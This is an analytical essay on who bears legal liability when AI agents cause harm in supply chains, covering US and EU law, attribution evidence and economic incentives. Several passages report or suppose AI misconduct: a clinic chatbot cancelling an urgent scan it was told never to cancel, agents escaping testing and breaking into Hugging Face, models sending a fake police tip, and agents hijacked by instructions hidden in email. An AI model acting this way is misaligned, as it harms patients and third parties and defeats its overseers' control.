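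AB 316 therefore changes less than it might seem to, because courts already had little sympathy for the defence. Air Canada, for example, lost when it denied responsibility for what its chatbot had said. The law is still useful because it prevents defendants from spending months of a trial arguing that the agent acted independently. Defendants can still blame an outside person. If a criminal hijacked an agent by hiding instructions in an email, the developer could argue that the criminal broke the chain of responsibility, unless the developer should have protected the agent against this.

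The ban would make little difference in the original clinic example, because the chatbot did the job it was given, but did it badly. Suppose the chatbot also manages the clinic's calendar. The clinic tells it to shorten the waiting list but never to cancel an urgent appointment. The chatbot cancels the patient's urgent brain scan anyway, and the patient has a stroke and loses the same $1,000,000.

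In California, the developer, the integrator and the clinic could not use the chatbot's disobedience as a defence. The clinic might still argue that it had no reason to expect disobedience, particularly if the sales material promised that the chatbot always followed such rules. This would be harder for the integrator to argue, because it connected the chatbot to the calendar and could have set the calendar to refuse any cancellation that a nurse had not approved. Restricting an agent's access prevents actions that an instruction only forbids. A firm that knows agents sometimes ignore instructions, but relies on instructions alone to prevent a serious harm, has probably been careless.

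The developer's liability would depend on what it knew and what it told the integrator. AB 316 doesn't help a jury decide whether the developer should pay 20% or 60% of the loss.

### Proposals in Washington

The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

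Existing law is narrower than what Bessent described. It makes creators liable for some of what they build, usually when somebody can prove carelessness or a defect. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who would treat the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." He is right about crimes that require intent, though a victim might still win a negligence claim. To make creators liable for everything their agents do, the administration would need Congress to change the law.

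Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced one such change, the AI Agent Accountability Act, as Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes the bill more fully. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Operators, meaning here whoever runs the agent, would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack and they failed to take reasonable precautions. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and state attorneys general could prosecute alongside the federal government.

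The bill directly addresses the missing intent, and its division of duties makes sense for a supply chain because a developer can test whether a model is able to hack, while a small business running the finished agent usually can't. But the standard for developers is close to ordinary negligence, which is unusually low for a serious crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. It would be fairer to require recklessness for criminal charges and leave "should have known" for civil claims. Shortly before the bill appeared, Hawley described his plan in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) as covering "reckless" design and deployment, which is a higher standard.

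Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

| | White House preference | Hawley–Murphy bill | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would be liable | "Creators", under existing law | Developers and operators of agents | Developers |
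| To whom | Anyone who already has a claim | Prosecutors and hacking victims | Third parties harmed by agents |
| On what standard | Mostly negligence or a defective product | Developers: lack of reasonable precautions. Operators: knowledge that the agent would cause reckless damage | Liability despite reasonable care |
| Status in autumn 2026 | A stated policy | Introduced in the Senate | A draft |

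After the Hugging Face break-in, a claim under the Hawley–Murphy bill would depend on whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, while under Trahan's draft those precautions would not matter. The Hawley–Murphy bill would probably not apply to the clinic's calendar case, because the chatbot had permission to use the calendar and nobody hacked anything.

Many Republicans oppose new rules for AI because they fear falling behind China. Roll Call reported that most of Hawley's Republican colleagues stressed competition with China at a Senate hearing on 30 September. The day before, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". A moral commitment may change how companies behave, but it would not give Hugging Face a legal claim.

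### When reasonable care is not enough

Trahan's draft assumes that being careful should not always be a defence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, likewise urged the senators to adopt strict liability for AI developers, although he thinks existing negligence law is flexible enough to reach many cases. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

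Suppose a developer runs 200,000 tests a year on powerful agents. It takes every precaution that is worth its cost, but one test in 50,000 still ends in a break-in that costs some outsider $500,000. That averages four break-ins and $2 million of damage a year. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing because it did all that a court could reasonably ask, so the outsiders pay for damage from tests that they didn't agree to and may gain nothing from. Under strict liability, the developer pays for that damage.

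The law has long held people responsible for harm that their dangerous animals do on their own. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, however good the fence was. The keeper of an ordinary dog was traditionally held to the same strict liability only after learning that the dog was dangerous. Agents that have repeatedly escaped from testing look more like a dog with a history of biting than like ordinary software.

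The best reply is that reasonable care includes deciding whether to do something at all. Running an agent is careless if the company can't contain it well enough and the expected damage exceeds the benefit. A company can therefore be negligent even when no precaution would have made its agent safe. The known incidents also don't prove that reasonable care fails. If California's allegations are true, OpenAI removed safeguards, missed warnings and learned of the attack from the victim. Fixing these ordinary failings might have prevented the break-in. More than 80 losses of control show that one company's precautions were inadequate, but adequate ones may still be possible.

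Blycha and colleagues also object that many firms may stop using agents if the law imposes strict liability on deployers before firms have a good way to manage and insure the risk. Even under strict liability, a court would still have to determine which firm's agent did the damage.

The reply shows that strict liability is not the only rule that can cover harm by rogue agents, but it gives no reason why outsiders should bear the remaining $2 million. Even if the tests are worth running, the company chose to run them and profits from them, so its case for leaving strangers with the bill is weaker than their case for refusing it. This favours strict liability for developers that test or run very capable agents on a large scale, at least towards people who never agreed to the risk. The argument is much weaker for a clinic that runs one calendar agent as its supplier intended, because liability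 for a single cancelled scan could close the clinic, whereas the developer could spread the cost of four break-ins over 200,000 tests.

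## Can the cause be traced to one link, and who must prove it?

Even under strict liability, the injured person must show whose system did the damage, and in a negligence claim they must also prove carelessness. The firms hold nearly all of this evidence. The patient in the clinic example may have a copy of the chat, but the developer has the test results, the integrator knows why it removed the flag, and the clinic has the staff rota. The Future of Life Institute has argued that AI systems can make it difficult or even impossible for victims to gather the evidence they need.

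People who ask what caused the harm may be asking any of three questions:

1. Did the chatbot's advice cause the patient's loss?
2. Which component caused the chatbot to give that advice?
3. Whose decision caused the flaw in that component?

### Whether the advice caused the loss

The first question is mainly medical. A chat log shows what the chatbot advised and when, but not what the patient would have done with better advice or whether treatment would have worked. Doctors generally give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours of a stroke's first symptoms. If the patient opened the chat after six hours, good advice might have helped much less.

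Suppose prompt treatment would have prevented the disability in 40% of similar patients. Under the ordinary rule, the patient receives no compensation because the advice probably made no difference. Some American states would instead compensate the patient for the lost chance, here with $400,000.

### Which component produced the advice

Answering the second question requires more than a record of the conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part around it, such as filters, so that investigators can see what each one contributed. In the clinic example, such logs would show that the model advised the patient to wait and that no later step could have sent the case to a nurse.

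Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how much such records help when several AI agents work together. They collected 220 failed runs, and experts labelled the agent responsible and the step where each run went wrong. An AI investigator that saw the full records named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. When it saw only the agents' outputs, without their instructions or the messages they received, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun the system from a suspect step raised its accuracy on the step only to 33.3%. Newer models may do better, but the experts also disagreed on some cases when they first labelled them.

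Investigators can also disagree because they use different rules about whom to blame. If one agent makes a mistake and a second agent fails in its job of catching it, Chen and colleagues blame the second. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that correcting any of several errors might have saved a run, but by convention it blames the earliest. In the clinic example, the first rule would assign blame to the failed safeguard and the second to the model. Either convention is useful to an engineer, who needs one place to start repairs. But a court can hold several firms responsible, and it should not treat the choice of convention as a finding of fact.

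*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that detailed logs of each part of a system can still miss what happened between the parts, and that nobody can faithfully recover evidence the system did not record at the time. Firms can also alter their logs. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for a sealed recorder, is based on the view that "a log anyone can edit is not evidence". Courts are less strict, since they accept ordinary business records and let the other side challenge them, but a sealed log would give that side less to challenge.

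### Which version of the model was running

The developer's test results help the patient only if the developer tested the same model that gave the advice. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) examined the code that OpenAI attaches to answers to identify the system behind them. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, the code did not stay stable for any of the six, even those with a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed. A new code may mean only that OpenAI changed its hardware or serving software, so this does not prove that the models behaved differently. But a customer can't use the code to prove that a model stayed the same.

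Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. A researcher who had tested GPT-4o a week earlier could not tell whether the results still applied. If the developer in the clinic example tested its model in March and the patient used the chatbot in June, the developer could say it had fixed the weakness in between, and only its own records would show whether that was true.

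Outsiders can detect some changes to a model if they start testing early enough. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect a single step of further training. It needs the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, but only 23% of the services the researchers reached through one large marketplace provided them. In *API-TAIL* (2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues could detect a provider substituting another model 10% of the time with a few hundred requests, at a cost of cents. A clinic could afford such checks, but it would have to run them before anyone was hurt, because a later test alone can't show which model was in use at the time.

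### Whose decision caused the flaw

To hold the data supplier liable, the patient would have to show that the supplier's wrong labels made the model understate urgent symptoms. Researchers try to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples with "influence functions", which estimate how the output would differ if the model had been trained without a given example.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked these estimates by retraining small models. They removed the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or supported a fact, and confirmed which patterns and facts the model then failed to learn. They then looked at the ten training sentences that each method ranked as most influential. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. Many of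 the others mentioned only one half, so they may have been relevant without stating the fact. The researchers warn that relying on these methods could lead to "unwarranted blame".

The retraining also revealed a problem for anyone suing a data supplier. One model had learned roughly 660 of the facts supported by its training text. After the researchers removed the supporting sentences and retrained it, it failed on only 261 of those facts. A data supplier could similarly argue that the model would have learned to understate symptoms from other data, even if the supplier's labels had been right.

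Different attribution methods also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on 35 models and tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another would rank higher. When the methods were of different types, the predictions were usually right no more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. In a lawsuit, each side's expert would have a reason to do so.

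A direct experiment would be better evidence. If the developer used the supplier's dialogues only to adapt a finished model, an expert could correct the labels, repeat that training and run the same tests on both versions. But the patient would need a court order to get the data and the model, and repeating the full training of a large model would be far too expensive.

The patient's claim against the developer doesn't depend on which training examples caused the weakness, because the developer knew about it. The best evidence that it knew is ordinary records, such as a dated test report and the emails of whoever approved the release.

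Such paperwork is often imperfect. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, and 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. But 16% had found problems in the records, such as missing details, and 23 people reported that staff had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues changing large amounts of data to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. The researchers recruited online, and most participants had no more than five years' experience, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

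### The excuse shared by the integrator and the clinic

Even perfect records would not settle the dispute between the integrator and the clinic. They agree on the facts, but each relies on the other's fault to avoid being found a cause of the harm under the ordinary test.

American courts make an exception to that test when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), two fires joined and burned a man's property in Wisconsin. The railway had started one of them, nobody knew who had started the other, and either alone would have destroyed the property. The court held the railway liable for the whole loss, because otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of the law, each of several acts counts as a cause if it alone would have caused the harm at the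 same time.

Once the model had given bad advice, either removing the flag or short staffing was enough on its own to let it through. Under this rule, both firms caused the harm, and neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other's fault.

The clinic's best reply comes from *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928). A company had rented out a car with bad brakes, and the car hit a pedestrian. The Alabama Supreme Court held that the bad brakes were not a cause if the driver had never tried to use them. The clinic would say that its staffing was like those brakes, since no alert ever tested it. The comparison with a torch that has neither a bulb nor a battery is a good answer. But even a court that followed *Saunders* would excuse only the clinic, because it would be treating the missing flag as the failure that caused the harm. The integrator could then no longer blame the staffing,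 so the patient could lose against the clinic but should not lose against both.

### How the EU eases the burden of proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, deals with missing evidence in several steps. If the patient sued the developer and the integrator under it, they would work like this:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The chat and the hospital's diagnosis would probably be enough.
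2. The court orders both firms to disclose relevant evidence they hold, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can also require them to present it in a form that is easy to understand.
3. If a firm does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. It presumes the same if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
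4. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage.
5. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, the patient needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
6. The firms can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The European Union explains in the directive's preamble that a claimant should not have to describe an AI system's particular characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. It also contrasts the fifth step with national rules that often require a high degree of probability, so the change will matter most in countries with such rules.

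When suing the integrator, the patient also doesn't have to identify which component was at fault, because the integrator is liable for the whole chatbot. The second and third questions matter later, when the integrator tries to recover money from the developer. In that dispute, both parties are companies with records and experts.

These rules have gaps. The disclosure duty covers only defendants, so a patient who sued the integrator alone could not use it to get the developer's test results. The duty would not usually help against the clinic, which supplied a service. The preamble says that courts should presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires. But the EU has postponed the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems, so for now this presumption will apply only where another law requires logs.

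### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault, including those suing a deployer such as the clinic. Under the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, if a firm had refused to hand over evidence about a high-risk system, a victim could have asked a court to order its disclosure before suing. The court could also have ordered firms to preserve evidence. If a defendant disobeyed either order during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

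The proposal would also have let courts presume a link between a firm's fault and what the AI system produced or failed to produce. The claimant first had to prove the fault, unless the court presumed it, and show that the output or lack of output had led to the damage. The fault also had to be reasonably likely to have influenced the output or lack of it. For systems not classed as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

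| What has to be shown | Ordinary fault claim | Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice caused the loss | Patient proves it | Presumed if the defect typically causes such harm | Patient proves it |
| The fault or defect led to the advice | Patient proves it | Patient shows that the chatbot was defective | Presumed if reasonably likely |
| A firm was careless | Patient proves it | Not required | Patient proves it, unless the firm withheld evidence |

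The presumption would have helped against the integrator, because the missing alert was something the system failed to produce. It would have helped less against the clinic, because it might not have covered the clinic's main fault, hiring too few nurses. That fault affected whether anyone corrected what the chatbot wrote, but not what it wrote in the first place.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", although some lawmakers and member states resisted (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, 2025, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*). One committee of the European Parliament had called the directive premature and unnecessary (European Parliament,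 *AI liability directive*). Victims who must prove fault therefore still depend on 27 sets of national rules.

Botero Arcila's report for Mozilla offers a possible replacement. In Mozilla's summary, lawmakers should first choose between fault and a stricter rule, then decide how the firms share liability, and finally address the victim's lack of information. Botero Arcila recommends shared liability for fault. The law would also ease the burden of proof or shift it to the firms, and give victims better access to evidence. This would suit the original clinic example, where there is plenty of fault to find, but it would not help a patient who was hurt even though every firm had been careful.

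If the burden of proof shifts to firms, some will pay for harm they did not cause. That seems acceptable when the firm controls the evidence and could have kept better records. But it would be unfair to make a data supplier prove that its labels had no effect on a model it has never been allowed to examine.

### Chains that AI agents assemble

All these rules assume that somebody can list the firms involved. In a June 2026 analysis for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan describes systems in which one company's agent receives a request, divides it into tasks and passes them to agents from other companies. No human chooses the combination of agents, and the deployer may not know which ones took part.

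Suppose the clinic's chatbot uses a second firm's agent to judge urgency and sends it the number 2, meaning that the symptoms began two hours ago. The second agent reads the number as days and reports that the danger has passed, so the chatbot tells the patient to wait. Each agent's log looks normal, and the error appears only when someone compares what one agent sent with how the other read it.

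Srinivasan argues that existing law fits such chains badly. The rule on component parts assumes that an assembler chose the parts. The rule that makes employers answer for employees requires someone to have authorised the work. Joint liability requires evidence of what each firm contributed, which most of these systems do not record. She also objects that California's ban on the autonomy defence does not specify which of several companies it covers. That objection seems weaker, since the ban covers them all, though it leaves open which of them must pay.

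She proposes three changes:

- Every time one agent hands work to another, the system should record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it.
- Each agent should have a verifiable identity that links it to its developer.
- Legislators should set a default rule for who pays: joint and several liability, shares according to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

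The American standards agency NIST is working on agent identity, and engineers have already published conventions for recording agents' actions, but Srinivasan points out that no law requires companies to use them. In the example, the court would be able to see from a log of the handoff that the unit was missing, but it would still need her third proposal to decide who should have specified the unit.

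Dividing liability according to fault would help the patient least of the three defaults, because it requires the evidence that is missing. The presumption against the coordinator's developer is better. Although nobody chose this combination of agents, someone let the coordinator pick its own partners and could have limited it to a tested list. The developer should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that the clinic wrote the list or switched off the limit.

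### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A complete log of a medical chatbot contains a lot of private health information, and a manager might also use it to monitor nurses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller ones only when a case needs it. Deleting logs early would also protect privacy, but it could destroy evidence needed in court. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. If the clinic erased every chat after a month, the best evidence might disappear before an injured patient had left hospital. A reasonable compromise would be to delete routine chats fairly soon, but keep everything about a patient who reports an injury or goes to an emergency department.

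Developers also worry that a lawsuit will expose their trade secrets to competitors. The directive lets courts restrict who may see a document or attend a hearing, and its preamble mentions redacted copies. This should be enough for most test results, which a court-appointed expert can read without publishing. A small firm would find it harder to share its methods with a larger rival that was a defendant in the same case, so the court might have to limit access to the rival's outside lawyers and experts.

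The cost of storing logs is a weaker objection. A million chats of 2,000 words each take up about 12 gigabytes, and even logs a hundred times as long would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Experts cost much more, and a patient may have to pay one before knowing whether there is a case. Mozilla therefore asked lawmakers to explore having defendants share or bear this cost. That could ruin a small integrator, especially if the claim turned out to be baseless. It would be fairer to move the cost only after a court has found the claim plausible, which the directive already requires before disclosure.

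## Which rule leads the chain to prevent harm?

Liability rules determine who pays after someone gets hurt. They also affect what firms do beforehand, because a developer that expects to pay for missed strokes has a reason to prevent them. Economists who study the law judge the rules largely by this effect, and some of their results are awkward for supply chains.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If a developer can prevent a $1,000,000 stroke for $1,000, and a clinic can prevent it only for $50,000, we want the developer to act. Making the developer pay for the stroke gives it a reason to do so, whether or not it was careless.

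American judges often use a different comparison, the Hand test, which treats a firm as negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The court has to estimate both amounts itself. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed an easier task for the court, which would decide only which party was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result, and make that party pay. This has some appeal for AI, because a judge knows much less than the developer about what it costs to retrain a model.

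Which party in a supply chain can prevent harm most cheaply depends on what goes wrong. A weakness in the model is cheapest for the developer to correct, a missing alert is cheapest for the integrator to restore, and only the clinic can hire more nurses. A firm deciding how much to spend on safety doesn't know which of these failures will happen.

Often several parties also have to act together to prevent harm. Suppose that in the clinic example restoring the flag would cost $2,000 a year and hiring enough nurses would cost $80,000. The integrator looks like the cheapest cost avoider, but the flag alone would not have saved the patient.

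Calabresi's partial answer is that when it is unclear who can avoid a loss most cheaply, the loss should fall on whoever can most easily persuade the others to act. Here that is probably the integrator, which could refuse to sell the chatbot to clinics that assign more than ten chats to each nurse. It would have much less success persuading a large developer to retrain its model.

### Fault in the arrangement

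Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, suggest looking at how the parties' controls fit together. They draw on the engineering theory of system safety, which *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces to Nancy Leveson's work. In this theory, safety depends on both the machine and the people and institutions around it. Fraser and Suzor therefore want courts to pay less attention to a single wrong output and more to the conditions that made harm likely, such as what the system lets people do, where they use it, and how the organisations involved work.

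Fraser's *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability* gives the example of companion chatbots. Nobody could have predicted which sentence would harm which user. But computer scientists had known since the 1960s that people attribute feelings to even very simple chatbots. Some companies marketed companion chatbots to people with mental illness, let children use them, and offered characters such as a "possessive girlfriend". People controlled each of these choices, and the danger of combining them was easy to see.

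In the clinic example, the dangerous arrangement combined the weak model, the missing flag and the low staffing. If we judge each firm by its part in that arrangement, reasonable care includes asking about the neighbouring controls. The integrator, for example, should have asked how many nurses would be watching.

This makes it easier to see what each firm should have done. It also tends to put more firms at fault, so each firm's share of the damages may be too small to change its behaviour.

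### What happens when firms share a loss

Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The developer could halve that chance by spending $30,000 a year. This spending is worthwhile because it would prevent $50,000 of expected loss a year.

If the developer has to pay 30% of any loss, however careful it was, the $30,000 fix saves it only $15,000, so it doesn't make the fix. It would make the fix if it had to pay the whole loss, because it would then save $50,000. The fix saves the developer more than it costs only if the developer's share exceeds 60%.

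The parties that bear the other 70% would save $35,000 from the fix, so they could offer the developer money to make it. One large customer might do this. But if a hundred clinics shared that 70% equally, each would save $350 and would prefer to let the other ninety-nine pay.

The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose several people produce something together, and an outsider can see the output but not what each person did. Then no way of dividing the whole output among them gives everyone the right incentive. Each person bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit, because the shares can't all be 100%.

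The law can make each firm treat the whole loss as its own if the firms' payments don't have to add up to that loss. For example, if a patient's stroke causes a $1,000,000 loss, the developer, the integrator and the clinic could each have to pay $1,000,000, with the patient receiving $1,000,000 and the government the other $2,000,000. But charging $3,000,000 for a $1,000,000 injury could drive firms out of useful work, and they would have a strong reason to settle with the patient secretly.

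A negligence rule can restore the incentive without charging anyone twice, because the court looks at what each firm did. A developer that makes the fix owes nothing. If it doesn't, and everyone else is careful, it pays for all the harm the fix would have prevented, an average of $50,000 a year. It therefore spends the $30,000 on the fix. The integrator and the clinic face the same kind of choice, so if each expects the others to be careful, each has a reason to be careful too.

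The incentive is weaker when a firm expects the others to be careless. If the court would also blame the other firms and assign the developer only 30% of that $50,000, the fix again saves the developer only $15,000. Joint and several liability increases that saving only if the developer can't recover the others' shares, for example because they are bankrupt.

Negligence also works only if the court can find out that a fix was available and that the developer didn't make it, because firms that can hide their carelessness have less reason to be careful. This is why Mozilla wants fault to be easier to prove.

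Under negligence, even a perfectly informed court would not make a careful firm pay for the harm its precautions don't prevent. This is the main economic argument for making developers strictly liable, and Steven Shavell analysed the problem in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*. After the fix, the chatbot still causes $50,000 of expected harm a year. If it is worth only $40,000 a year to the developer and its customers, the developer should withdraw it, but under negligence it has no financial reason to.

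### Firms too poor to pay

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) also studies what happens when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an integrator with $200,000 in assets, instead of the developer, has to decide whether to make the $30,000 fix. It is liable for the whole $1,000,000, but it can't lose more than $200,000. Halving a 10% chance of losing $200,000 is worth $10,000 to the integrator, so it won't spend $30,000. The fix would make financial sense only if the integrator had more than $600,000 in assets.

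A larger damages award would make no difference to an integrator that already can't pay in full. It also has little reason to buy insurance against losses it would never have to pay, which is one argument for making insurance compulsory. Another solution is to make the developer cover whatever the integrator can't pay. The developer would then have a reason to refuse reckless customers or charge them more.

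That works best when the developer can tell which customers are reckless. If it can't, it may raise prices for all of them or stop selling to clinics altogether.

### Developer or operator

A firm can also become less careful because somebody else is liable. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) model this mathematically with a developer and an operator, such as a doctor. The developer can spend money to make its AI more accurate, but the operator can't see how much it spends. The operator can pay to check the AI's answer, and the check sometimes reveals that the answer is unreliable.

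If the operator is liable, it has the right incentive to check, but the developer has too little reason to improve the AI. Making the developer liable increases its investment but gives the operator less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability is better only when it makes the operator check and the checking is important. In their view, the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough. They also find that improving the technology can backfire by leading operators to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile.

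In the clinic example, making the nurse liable would achieve almost nothing, but making the clinic liable could lead it to hire more nurses. The model has no integrator and uses no data from real firms, so we can't use it to predict when AI will be accurate enough for the change.

### Whose job prevention seems to be

These calculations treat each firm as one person weighing costs. In practice, an engineer has to notice a danger and believe it is their job to act. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. They asked the engineers about questions from responsible AI guidelines, such as how a system might harm people. The engineers often thought these questions were outside their power, skills or responsibility, and they believed some of the work belonged to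 whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

This attitude is partly reasonable, because an engineer who builds a general-purpose component often can't know how customers will use it, but it becomes dangerous when everyone has it. Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common the attitude is, and they don't show whether the engineers would behave differently if their employers faced larger claims. But they suggest that liability will prevent little harm unless managers turn it into specific tasks, such as sending every customer the test results on urgent symptoms.

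The risk of losing customers could also encourage firms to be careful, but the loss may hurt the wrong firm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example. One company's model transcribes what doctors dictate, and another company's model uses those records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the dictation model overall but makes it worse at recognising a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis predictions get worse, and several hospitals drop the sepsis model. The dictation company loses nothing and may never hear about the problem.

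Stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing the next one are different tasks, and which of them are possible depends partly on who owns the parts of the chain.

| Who supplies the hospital | What makes a remedy easier | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| One firm supplies the whole system | It can trace and repair the fault itself | It has little reason to admit fault, and the hospital can't easily drop one part |
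| One firm supplies both models, and another runs the patient records | The records firm can see changes in the models and their effects | The records firm can't repair the models, and the hospital may have to give up both |
| A different firm supplies each part | The hospital can switch to another sepsis model | The new model may rely on the same dictation model, and nobody may find the cause |

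This analysis uses an imagined case, but it shows why the clinic can't be expected to protect its patients just by changing suppliers. If every triage chatbot on the market uses the same developer's model, the clinic could switch integrators and still have the same weakness.

### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

The best evidence on suing suppliers comes from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants began to break apart inside patients, and the company went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had made the Teflon in the implants, about five cents' worth in each. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

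In January 1993 DuPont told customers it would stop selling materials for permanent implants. Other large suppliers also left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo measured the effect by counting patent applications from 1985 to 1995. They compared how patenting changed after Vitek's bankruptcy in types of technology that were mostly implants and in other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products had themselves caused widespread complaints. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Patenting of the plastics used in implants did not fall, probably because suppliers earned nearly all their money elsewhere.

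The evidence points mainly to suppliers, rather than patients' fear of implants, as the cause of the decline in patenting. American firms' implant patenting fell even relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad, and hospital records showed no significant drop in implant operations. We can't tell from the number of patents whether patients were worse off, since some of the missing implants might have been dangerous. But the decline affected highly cited patents as well as minor ones.

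In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects suppliers of raw materials and parts for implants from liability, unless they helped design or make the implant, or their own material was defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting had recovered to about its earlier level relative to patenting of other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered the old ones better protection in their contracts.

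### How far the implant case applies to AI

Galasso and Luo expect the same problem where a large supplier serves many industries, its customers are often small firms that might go bankrupt, and the harm is hard to predict or cover in a contract. They name AI as a likely example. A developer that earns little from clinics might ban medical uses if every missed stroke led to a lawsuit, even if it expected to win. Large hospital groups could perhaps negotiate an exception, but small clinics would lose access.

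The cases also differ in important ways. DuPont couldn't control its material after selling it, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers can still control the model. Implants made up a negligible part of the plastics suppliers' revenue, but some AI developers sell products specifically for healthcare and would have more to lose by leaving that market. And Vitek had chosen to put an ordinary industrial material into people's jaws, while the developer in the clinic example knew of a flaw in its own model.

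The implant case is therefore a good argument against making developers pay for everything their customers do with a model. But it gives little support for protecting developers from claims about known flaws in their own models, because the 1998 Act didn't protect a supplier whose own material was defective.

### When patients sued the makers

Lawsuits against the makers of defective devices had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it became about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product of the same type. Its competitors also slowed down, but by less. The effect didn't spread to other types of device, and it disappeared soon after the lawsuits ended.

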